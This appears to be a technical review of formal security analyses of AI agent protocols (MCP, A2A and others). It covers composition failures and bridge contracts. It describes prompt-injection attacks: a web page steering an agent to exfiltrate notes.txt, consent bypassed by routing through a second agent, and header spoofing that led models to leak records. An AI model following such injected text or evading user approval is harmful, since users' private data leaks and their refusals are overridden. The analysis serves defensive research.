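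A2A's delegation failure depends on an attacker. In the counterexample, one agent delegates a right to a second agent, and an adversarial step then passes it on with a wider scope than the second agent received. Zheng and colleagues label this as framework hardening because A2A has no rule that limits what agents pass on. The trace shows that the protocol doesn't stop the wider delegation, but a file server with its own access rules might still refuse to act on it.

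### Who has to provide each control

AgentThread also records who is responsible for each control and whether the library enforces it. According to these records, no protocol makes anyone responsible for the rule that the Snyk attack broke, and the library doesn't enforce it.

Zheng and colleagues compiled 35 records of this kind for four protocols, leaving out IBM's because it is no longer active. They counted 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification assigns a duty to someone but the library has no mechanism to enforce it. Only one security control, ANP's identity check, had both an owner and working enforcement. The other enforced controls concern the format of messages and the order of session events.

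The 18 gaps leave developers without protection from the library alone, so they have to build the missing controls separately. The study doesn't measure how many have done so. The gaps aren't necessarily faults in the libraries. A library that carries messages has no screen on which to ask a user for consent, so that duty may belong to the host.

### The earlier study

*AgentRFC*, from March 2026, is a forerunner of this work but doesn't independently confirm it, because both of its authors also worked on AgentThread. Zheng and Zhang used a similar method with smaller models and reported 33 failures in specifications and 42 software tests. Their four labels correspond to AgentThread's.

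Some verdicts changed between March and June 2026. In March, Zheng and Zhang used ANP as their example of an underspecified protocol, with minimal rules for message format and vague rules for closing sessions. In June, it passed the checks on messages, sessions and identity. The two studies may have used different documents, since the March paper calls ANP by a different name and describes it as a white paper on negotiation. The March paper also said that no protocol cryptographically bound manifests to their authors, and that signing A2A's agent cards was optional, but A2A passed that check in June. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the change. The verdicts evidently depend on which documents the researchers choose and how strictly they read an optional feature.

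### Properties that nobody has checked yet

Allegrini and colleagues describe how an agent system should behave, but they do not test any existing protocol. Their first model covers a host that interprets a request, divides it into sub-tasks and assigns these to tools or other agents. Their second follows one sub-task through states such as "ready", "in progress", "completed" and "error". They derived both models from MCP, A2A and common ways of building agents, and their 30 properties refer to the states of these models.

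The paper reports no model-checking run. Its case study argues that the properties would constrain attackers at four points in the system, and it leaves automatically extracting models from code to future work. Its rule that the host must validate outside tools assumes that a validation module exists and works correctly. Its defense against prompt injection relies partly on a property that every request must lead to a clarifying question or a plan, but a host that plans to send notes.txt to an attacker also satisfies this property.

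A model checker could also have shown that some of the properties conflict:

1. The host eventually starts every sub-task in its plan.
2. The host starts a sub-task only after completing everything it depends on.
3. The host replies to the user only after starting every sub-task.
4. Once a sub-task enters the "error" state, it stays there.

Suppose the plan is to fetch a web page and then summarise it, but the website has shut down. The fetch stays in "error" permanently, so the first property requires the host to start the summary while the second forbids it. The third property then prevents the host from telling the user that the site is gone. A system can satisfy all four properties only if no sub-task that another depends on ever fails permanently.

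### Checks by other researchers

None of the other studies repeats AgentThread's checks, but Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, tested the same version of MCP's Python library. They compared the library only with requirements that MCP itself publishes, so nobody can object that the researchers invented the standard. For each implementation I, they define the gap as:

```
Gap(I) = requirements in the specification \ requirements that I enforces
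```

They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one. For example, MCP defines a cost preference as a number from 0 to 1, but the Python library accepts 1001. Both libraries passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official test suite, which found none of these gaps. Such suites send messages to running software, and a test program built on a library may be unable to construct the invalid message that would reveal the problem.

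Most of the gaps concern message format, and accepting a cost preference of 1001 is not an attack. But the gaps do matter for one AgentThread result, that MCP fails the check on well-formed messages, which was not confirmed in software. Sun and colleagues show that the library accepts messages it should reject, although Zheng and Zhang were referring to a different weakness, the lack of rules on where a message ends when the server runs locally.

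Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, used Tamarin, which can cover any number of simultaneous sessions. They examined AP2 and three other payment protocols, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol, yet another protocol abbreviated as ACP. Many of their properties have this form:

```
∀ x, i : Effect(x) at i ⇒ ∃ j < i : Requirement(x) at j
```

Here x stands for the details of a transaction, such as the seller, amount and order. For example, a delivery at time i requires that someone paid for the same item at an earlier time j.

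Their method guards against two weaknesses of such studies. They finalize each property before running Tamarin, so a counterexample can't be both the reason for choosing a property and the evidence that the protocol breaks it. If a property fails and the protocol's documents support the failing run, they add the smallest missing rule to the model and check that the property now holds, which shows that the rule's absence caused the failure. AgentThread's workflow ends with the software test and has no comparable step.

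Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new findings. Jiang and colleagues tested the new findings for one protocol, x402, in three implementations and validated ten representative findings across the study. Tamarin's results, like TLC's, depend on whether each model matches its protocol.

### Newer versions and replies from maintainers

Some of AgentThread's findings no longer apply to the current protocols. For example, its finding on MCP's credentials concerned sessions, which MCP no longer has. The sanitising clause still applies, but only a new test could show how the latest library behaves.

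Version 1.0 of A2A is newer than the library tested but still does not specify what a permission covers or how to revoke it, so the finding on consent probably still applies. IBM's protocol has merged into A2A, so its eight failures no longer affect a protocol in active development, leaving 27 failures that do.

Zheng and Zhang wrote in March 2026 that they were still disclosing some findings to maintainers confidentially. The June paper reports no replies from maintainers. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) searched all ten official MCP libraries for unimplemented clauses of the specification and submitted 26 reports. Maintainers acknowledged 20 of the reports, gave five high priority, and invited the researchers to contribute their tool to a proposal for conformance testing.

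Those replies show that maintainers will fix omissions even where the specification doesn't strictly require the feature, but they don't establish that all the other results are serious. Yang and colleagues' tool marked 1,265 of the 1,270 missing clauses it found as exploitable, so its exploitability test excluded almost none of them. For example, the Python library doesn't notify clients when a server's list of tools changes, and Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could use this to change its tools silently. But a malicious server could omit the notification even if the library supported it. To detect the change, the host would have to compare the tool list with the version the user approved.

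### Defect or design choice

MCP's designers left many things optional on purpose. Yang and colleagues classified the 275 clauses in a mid-2025 version of the specification:

| Type of clause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional MUST | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST under a stated condition | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and similar | 138 | 50.2% |

They count the second row as optional because a developer can avoid the condition. This understates how many clauses are binding, since a server that uses HTTP must follow the rules for HTTP servers even though other servers run locally. Even so, half the clauses are advice or permission. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent whose tools never change doesn't need a rule about announcing changes, and that a protocol that imposed every such rule would suit fewer systems.

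Failing a property that a researcher wrote therefore doesn't by itself show that a protocol is defective. Zheng and Zhang recommend that, when the specification is silent, researchers present the failure as a feature request or a proposed addition. That is sensible for disclosure, but it groups very different omissions together. It matters more whether a careful developer could provide the missing control without the other party's cooperation.

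Developers using the Agent Client Protocol can often add security controls that the protocol lacks. Agents write files through the code editor, so the editor can refuse writes outside the project folder even though the protocol sets no such limit. An agent that can also run shell commands could get around this, but no message format would prevent that either. An MCP host can also ask its own user for consent and log its own calls. Leaving these controls to the application is defensible, but it is risky if most developers build only what the library provides.

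By contrast, when a third agent in an A2A delegation chain asks a file server for access, the server needs a record of what the user allowed and how each agent in between narrowed it. The assistant's developer can't supply this record alone, because every agent in the chain has to pass it on in a form the server can read. Companies can agree on an extension, as AP2's users do for payments, but the protection ends at the first agent that doesn't support the extension.

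A deliberate design choice can still leave users exposed. Zheng and colleagues cite a dispute over how MCP starts servers on a user's machine. The maintainers considered the reported behaviour intended, but developers of software built on MCP still had to add protections after researchers showed how to exploit it.

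## Safe composition

A code editor can refuse writes outside the project folder, and an MCP host can ask its user before calling a tool, but each control covers one connection. Safe composition means that the protection still holds when the connections are joined.

For state machines, joining has an exact meaning. Let M₁ and M₂ be models of two protocols, with variables v₁ and v₂ and none in common. The joined model has the actions of both, plus bridge actions that move state between them:

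```
Next ≜ (Next₁ ∧ v₂' = v₂) ∨ (Next₂ ∧ v₁' = v₁) ∨ Bridge
```

Without `Bridge`, every invariant of either protocol still holds, because each protocol's steps are stuttering steps for the other, leaving its variables unchanged. A bridge action reads one protocol's variables and changes the other's, as when a host copies a tool's reply into an A2A task. It can break an invariant of M₂ directly, for example by adding a right to an agent's set of rights without any grant. A bridge that uses only M₂'s ordinary actions preserves M₂'s invariants, but if it takes the arguments of those actions from M₁, it can still violate a property that can only be stated using both protocols' variables.

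### A leak in three permitted steps

The attack Snyk demonstrated is of this kind. In the running example, it has three steps, and each step obeys the rule of the server that carries it out.

| Step | Local rule | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page that the user named | The web server may contact any public address | Yes |
| Read notes.txt | The file server may read the user's folder | Yes |
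| Fetch the attacker's address, with the notes attached | The web server may contact any public address | Yes |

Let `sent` contain every item that has left the user's machine, and let `x.from` be the true sources of item x. Like `hist`, this field exists only in the model. The user wants:

```
NoLeak ≜ ∀ x ∈ sent : "file" ∉ x.from
```

The web server and the file server each satisfy `NoLeak` alone, because the web server has no files to send and the file server sends nothing out. Once the host connects them, the third step makes the formula false.

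Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general form of this argument. A system has a set of abilities, and rules state which abilities together produce another. The closure `cl(A)` is everything that a system starting with A can reach:

```
cl({read files})                     = {read files}
cl({contact websites})               = {contact websites}
cl({read files, contact websites})   = {read files, contact websites, leak files}
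```

Two sets of components can each be safe while their union is not. Spera proves that this requires a rule with at least two preconditions, and acknowledges that the mathematics is old. He concludes that no system can rely on checking components one at a time, however careful the design. That goes too far, since an operator who lets no component read private files prevents every combination from leaking them, though the operator also loses all harmless uses of those files.

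*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no certificate for single agents can permit exactly the safe combinations. In its example, agents A₁ and B₁ each hold half of one password, and A₂ and B₂ each hold half of another. A₁ is safe with B₂, and A₂ is safe with B₁, but A₁ and B₁ together can open an account. Certifying all four agents would therefore allow an unsafe pair, while rejecting any of them would rule out a safe one.

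### Avoiding an approval by changing protocol

Zheng and Zhang describe another failure, in which an operation that needs consent in one protocol goes through another that has no consent mechanism. Suppose the host asks the user before every MCP call that reads a file, but the second agent, which the host reaches over A2A, has its own access to the same file server. The host could then get a file through that agent without asking the user.

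| Event | The host's rule on MCP calls |
|---|---|
| The host asks to read notes.txt, and the user refuses | Holds, because no read takes place |
| The host sends the second agent a task: "Summarise notes.txt" | Holds, because this is an A2A message |
| The second agent reads the file with its own right | Holds, because the host made no call |
| The summary returns to the host | Holds |

The host never breaks its rule, yet the model ends up with the contents of a file that the user had refused to open. Zheng and Zhang classify this as a confused deputy, since the second agent uses its own right for somebody who lacks one. The rule fails because it refers to a type of message instead of what the message brings about:

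```
By message   McpCall(host, read, f) ⇒ Approved(user, read, f)
By effect    Read(f)                ⇒ Approved(user, read, f)
```

Only the file server handles every read, so it has to enforce the second formula, and it needs the user's approval in a form it can verify. The approval also has to keep its meaning when a bridge translates it between protocols. A user may have approved an MCP tool called "read file", while the second agent's card lists a skill called "document summary". Whoever writes the bridge decides whether approval of the first covers the second. In the models that join IBM's Agent Communication Protocol to MCP and to A2A, Zheng and colleagues found that the protocols' rules on consent and delegation differed and that the bridge resolved the difference silently.

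### Secrets that survive alone and escape together

Systems that each keep a secret can reveal it when connected, a problem familiar to researchers who study information flow. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties*, credits Daryl McCullough with raising it in 1987. McCullough's example counted messages and published whether the total was odd or even, and the same method works with single bits.

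A host has a secret bit h, such as whether notes.txt mentions an illness. The host picks a random bit a, the second agent picks a random bit b, and they exchange these privately. Each then publishes one bit, where ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

```
host publishes            h ⊕ a ⊕ b
second agent publishes    a ⊕ b
an observer computes      (h ⊕ a ⊕ b) ⊕ (a ⊕ b) = h
```

Neither bit leaks anything alone. The host's bit reveals nothing about h because the random a makes both values equally likely, and b hides the second agent's private input a. Each system therefore satisfies noninterference, but anyone who sees both bits learns the secret.

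Possibilistic properties restrict what an observer can deduce from which runs are possible, without considering how likely they are. McLean notes that they are neither safety nor liveness properties, so the standard theorem for joining components doesn't cover them. He describes them with functions that interleave two runs into a third, for example by combining the secret inputs of one run with the public events of another. A system has the property if interleaving any two of its possible runs gives another possible run. This is one way to work out which properties still hold after which kinds of connection.

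When a language model joins two protocols, testing what each agent reveals by itself is no more conclusive than in the example with bits. In that example, a label check stops the host from publishing its bit, because the host computes the bit from h and the bit is therefore labeled "secret" whatever random bits the host mixes in. This check is stricter than noninterference, so it still works when the protocols are connected, provided the bridge keeps the labels.

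### Protocols that share keys, or a context

In 1997 John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner showed how an attacker can design a protocol that is secure alone but breaks another protocol that uses the same keys. For example, a user might log in to a website by signing a random number, and approve bank payments by using the same key to sign a short code computed from each payment order. An attacker who runs the website can send the user the code for a payment instead of a random number. When the user signs it to log in, the attacker gets a valid payment order.

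The usual defence is to use separate keys for each protocol or to include the protocol's name in everything a party signs. This works just as well for agents' signed approvals and mandates. For example, if a user's signature covers the words "MCP tool call", an A2A agent can't present it as permission for a task.

A language model's context is also a shared resource, but this defence doesn't protect it. The host can write "the following text comes from an MCP tool" above a reply, but that doesn't guarantee the model will treat the reply as tool output.

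### Universal composability

Ran Canetti's universal composability framework, published in 2001, offers cryptographers a much stronger guarantee. The designer first describes an ideal service F, such as a messenger who delivers a letter unread. A real protocol π is as good as F if every attacker A on π has a counterpart S that attacks F, and no observer Z can tell the two situations apart:

```
∀ A : ∃ S : ∀ Z : Run(π, A, Z) ≈ Run(F, S, Z)
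```

Z chooses the inputs and reads the outputs, so it represents everything else that might be running concurrently. If the formula holds, a designer can prove that a larger system is secure when it uses F, and then replace F with π.

The theorem requires a complete definition of F and, in the basic version, that each copy of π does not share its keys or other state. It also assumes that attackers and observers have limited computing power. Many tasks are impossible in this framework without some trusted setup, such as a random string that all parties accept.

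Designers can meet these conditions for an encrypted connection under MCP or A2A. For the model, they can't fully define F, because nobody has a complete definition of an ideal summary or an ideal plan. A designer could use a very weak F that shows the whole context to the attacker, returns whatever text the attacker writes, and adds the correct labels. This F provides no guarantee about the text, but a label check doesn't require one. Putting text from two protocols into one context also breaks the condition on separate state, unless the designer models the whole context as one service.

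### Joining components by assumptions and guarantees

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed a less demanding method in the 1990s. Each component C must satisfy a guarantee G under an assumption A about its environment, often written ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩. C must satisfy G for at least one step longer than its environment satisfies A.

Components can rely on each other's promises. Suppose the host and the second agent each promise to label their messages correctly as long as every message they have received was labeled correctly. Whichever one sent the first wrong label would have received only correct labels until then, so it would have broken its promise. This argument works for safety properties but not for liveness. If each party promises to reply eventually provided the other does, both can stay silent forever without breaking a promise.

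*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this circular reasoning to agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations, and software called a shield limits the actions it can choose. A language model needs the same arrangement because nobody can prove that it will meet its obligations. Software around the model can enforce an obligation whatever text the model writes, if the obligation concerns labels, calls and messages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general framework for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems piece by piece, and lists contracts for agents with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge.

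### A contract for one bridge

For example, a host might read files over MCP and send tasks to a second agent over A2A. Text from private files should reach the second agent only if the user has approved it. The host's software records labels in `x.labels`, but these may differ from the true sources in `x.from`.

```
Source   the host gives every reply from the file server the label "file"
Model    text that the model writes gets every label in its context
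Bridge   Forward(x) ⇒ "file" ∉ x.labels ∨ Approved(user, x)
Route    only Forward adds items to sent
Goal     ∀ x ∈ sent : "file" ∈ x.from ⇒ Approved(user, x)
```

As a contract, the bridge assumes that any item containing file text has the label "file", and it guarantees the `Bridge` line. The proof is short:

1. At the start `sent` is empty, so the goal holds.
2. The text of notes.txt enters the context with the label "file", by `Source`.
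3. Everything the model writes afterwards has that label too, by `Model`, even if it paraphrases the notes.
4. The bridge's assumption therefore holds, and it forwards the text only after an approval, by `Bridge`.
5. No other action adds to `sent`, by `Route`, so the goal holds after every step.

If nobody specifies the bridge, `Forward` has no condition and step 4 fails. TLC would find a trace in which every MCP and A2A message is valid, but the host reads notes.txt, the model writes a task containing the file's text, and the host sends the task.

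The contract also doesn't constrain a bridge whose assumption is false. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which states contracts over an agent's tool calls, gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorised limit. If the service supplies nothing, the agent can refund any amount without breaking its contract. A bridge therefore also needs a rule for missing labels, and the cautious rule is to treat unlabelled text as private.

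`Route` is probably the hardest premise to establish, because shell commands and shared folders can bypass a bridge just as they bypass a protocol log.

Designers may want to rely on the model to enforce the bridge's rule. In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, Mahapatra (2026) tested four models in this role. Each model read an invented customer record over MCP, then either sent a message to a remote A2A agent or stopped. Its instructions prohibited sending confidential or sensitive content without authorisation. The versions of the record differed only in their opening header, which marked the record confidential, permitted sharing, or was absent. The table shows how many of 40 runs copied at least one of six details, such as a name or account number, into the message.

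| Model | Confidential | No header | "OK to share" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

Sharing a record whose header permits it is arguably correct behaviour, but the header is part of the record, so anyone who can edit the record can add a header that permits sharing. The contract's labels are outside the text, where an attacker can't reach them. The experiment used only ten records, each repeated four times per condition, and included no attacker. It counted only exact copies, so a count of zero doesn't rule out paraphrasing.

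In an earlier experiment, Mahapatra had the remote agent falsely claim that somebody had already approved an action. No model requested an action that would change anything, but none did so after a harmless message either, so the test can't show whether the models resist false approvals. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in 95% of runs after the harmless message but in only 25% after the false claim, mostly because it looked up more information instead.

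### AgentThread's joined models

Zheng and colleagues built eight models, each joining two protocols or two copies of the same protocol, and checked 43 security obligations. TLC found counterexamples to 30 of them.

| Joined protocols | Obligations | Counterexamples | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge widens an agent's rights |
| MCP and MCP, in a chain | 7 | 5 | Hostile text passes along the chain |
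| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | A request avoids consent |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | Two models of authority conflict |
| A2A and A2A, federated | 4 | 2 | Delegation widens rights between systems |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Hostile text causes a local action |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified identity doesn't make content safe |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified identity doesn't limit delegation |
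| Total | 43 | 30 | |

Of the 43 obligations, 31 concern boundary risks, which are attack paths that exist only because somebody joined the protocols. The other 12 concern the bridge's own contract, which forbids it, for example, to invent a login, alter the record of what somebody granted or hide a delegation. Zheng and colleagues don't report how the 30 counterexamples divide between the two groups, but at least 18 must concern boundary risks, since there are only 12 contract obligations.

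Unlike the contract worked out above, each of their bridge contracts is a list of the rights the bridge may use, such as writing to the context, reading files or contacting the network. An action can happen only if its right is on the list. A host that needs both file and network access for ordinary work has both on its list, so the contract allows the leak, though it does identify which of the bridge's rights made the leak possible. To prevent the leak, the contract would also need to restrict when the host may use the two rights together.

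Zheng and colleagues leave a further 40 checks, all of which passed, out of the total. These checks are meant to catch mistakes in the model, such as counters exceeding their limits or the two protocols' variables not staying separate. Passing them is not evidence that a protocol is secure, and counting them would have reduced the failure rate from 70% to 36%.

The rate also depends on which obligations the researchers include. In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang reported violations of 20 of 21 invariants in five joined models. The June table lists 29 obligations for the same five pairings, again with 20 counterexamples. The lower failure rate therefore seems to come from additional checks that pass, not from better protocols.

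The counterexample for MCP and A2A runs as follows:

1. An MCP tool returns hostile text, and nothing removes it.
2. The bridge carries the text to the A2A side and counts as compromised from then on.
3. The bridge gives an A2A agent more rights than its original grant.
4. Neither protocol has a complete record of this, because the bridge is outside both logs.

Zheng and Zhang describe the broken rule in words. As a formula, it is roughly:

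```
bridge_compromised ⇒ ∀ p : rights[p] ⊆ initial[p]
```

Read literally, this has the same flaw as the Original formula for delegation, which rejects rights that an agent properly received. MCP already fails the content check on its own, and A2A already fails the delegation check, so the trace does not show two secure protocols becoming insecure when combined. But combining them makes the attack much easier, because the attacker needs only a web page, whereas in A2A's own counterexample the attacker has to take part in the delegation.

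No software test confirms this trace. The nine tests on combined protocols cover only chained MCP servers and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, and four of them inspect source code or data types instead of running an attack. The other six pairings have been modeled but not tested in software.

### What pairs of protocols miss

Zheng and colleagues stop at pairs because a third protocol would multiply the number of states and make it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure. Even so, eight models don't cover every pair. If a protocol can also connect to itself, five protocols allow 15 pairs and 35 combinations of three.

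Some attacks need three parts, for example a server that supplies web pages but can't send anything out, another that reads private files, and a third that sends email to any address.

| Connected servers | Missing for the attack |
|---|---|
| Web pages and files | A way to send the files out |
| Web pages and email | Private files |
| Files and email | Hostile instructions |
| All three | Nothing |

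Checking each pair against this attack would reveal no violation. Snyk's attack needed only two servers because one of them both supplied the hostile page and sent the data out.

Spera's theory gives an exact test for when checking pairs of abilities finds every danger. A set of abilities is minimally unsafe if it can reach a forbidden result but would become safe if it lost any one member. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined abilities contain such a set, so checking pairs is enough if every minimally unsafe set has at most two members. The set here has three, so checking pairs would miss it.

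Deciding whether a set of abilities is minimally unsafe is hard in general (coNP-complete), but an operator could compute the full list of these sets once and then check each new group of agents quickly. The operator would still need to know every rule by which abilities combine, and a language model may find a combination that nobody listed, such as hiding a file's text in the title of a calendar invitation.

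### SentinelAgent's composition theorem

Patil takes a different approach and asks whether two delegation chains that each satisfy SentinelAgent's seven properties still satisfy them when they run together. The composition theorem has three cases:

| What the chains share | Claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Both chains keep all seven properties |
| Data that both can only read | Both chains keep all seven properties |
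| Data that at least one can change | Both keep them if the system rechecks affected chains after a change |

For cases without writes, the argument is that each property depends only on a chain's own tokens, so a second chain that doesn't alter those tokens can't make the property false. When one chain changes data that another reads, the trusted service rechecks the affected chain's purpose and rights. Patil tested 50 scenarios. In 45 of them there were no conflicting writes, and they were safe without the recheck. The other five involved simultaneous changes to citizens' records, and the recheck made them safe too.

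The locality argument is sound for the properties it covers, but it also means that they can't express a flow across chains. Suppose a shared record contains a hostile instruction to send a citizen's name to an outside partner in one chain and the diagnosis in another. Each chain may have permission to send its half. If the permitted calls and output types allow both messages, the partner receives a named medical record even though every token is valid. Checking for shared writes doesn't catch this, because neither chain writes to the record or passes anything to the other. A rule against this would have to compare what both chains sent, and no property in the list does that.

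Rechecking after a write has a similar gap. If the first chain writes the hostile instruction into the record, the service rechecks the second chain's rights and purpose. But the write changes neither those rights nor the task description that the intent check compares with the user's goal, so the second chain can pass and then follow the instruction.

If one agent works for both chains, its context is also shared data. The chains then belong in the third case, even if they never use the same database, unless the host gives each chain a separate conversation.

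Patil lists two open problems, which are influence between chains without a formal delegation and collusion between agents through side channels. The calculus also doesn't model consent, so the theorem can't rule out that somebody avoids an approval by using another chain. Patil plans to add a consent scope to each token, which would narrow along the chain as rights do.

### Who should own the rules for bridges

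Zheng and colleagues found no protocol that makes anyone responsible for security at the bridge between chained MCP servers, between an A2A coordinator and its agents, or between a coding agent and its MCP tools. Researchers who find a flaw there have nobody obvious to report it to, and each protocol's maintainer can reasonably reply that the fault lies outside that protocol.

The format belongs in a specification, because only a shared standard can ensure that the second agent recognises the host's labels and the user's approvals. A specification can also make refusal the default when they are missing. But MCP's rules don't bind A2A agents, and a rule about passing on labels has no effect if only one side adopts it. A specification also can't determine which of a company's files are private.

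The deployer, who installs the assistant and chooses its servers, does know that, and can avoid a dangerous combination by not connecting the email server to an assistant that reads private files. But few deployers can change the host's code, and a written policy doesn't stop a model from forwarding a file.

That leaves the host to enforce the rule, because it performs the `Forward` step and has the labels. MCP already makes the host responsible for interactions between servers. *A2ABreak* (2026), an analysis of A2A's specification, describes A2A agents as independent parties that hide their internal state by design. It describes MCP servers as fully under the host's control, which is too strong for a server that another company runs. The host does control what it sends to either, but it can't verify what an A2A agent does with the data, so it has to apply the rule before sending.

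The host can't do this for a bridge it doesn't know about. In a chain of MCP servers, the host calls one server, which passes the request to another and returns the reply as its own. Zheng and Zhang consider this the riskiest pattern, and all five of their invariants for it failed. Whoever forwards content should therefore be responsible, here the operator of the first server. A monitor that read every agent's context could find such flows. However, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* points out that the agents may belong to different parties with their own safety mechanisms. A host that can't tell whether a server relays requests should label the server's replies as if they came from the least trusted source it might contact.
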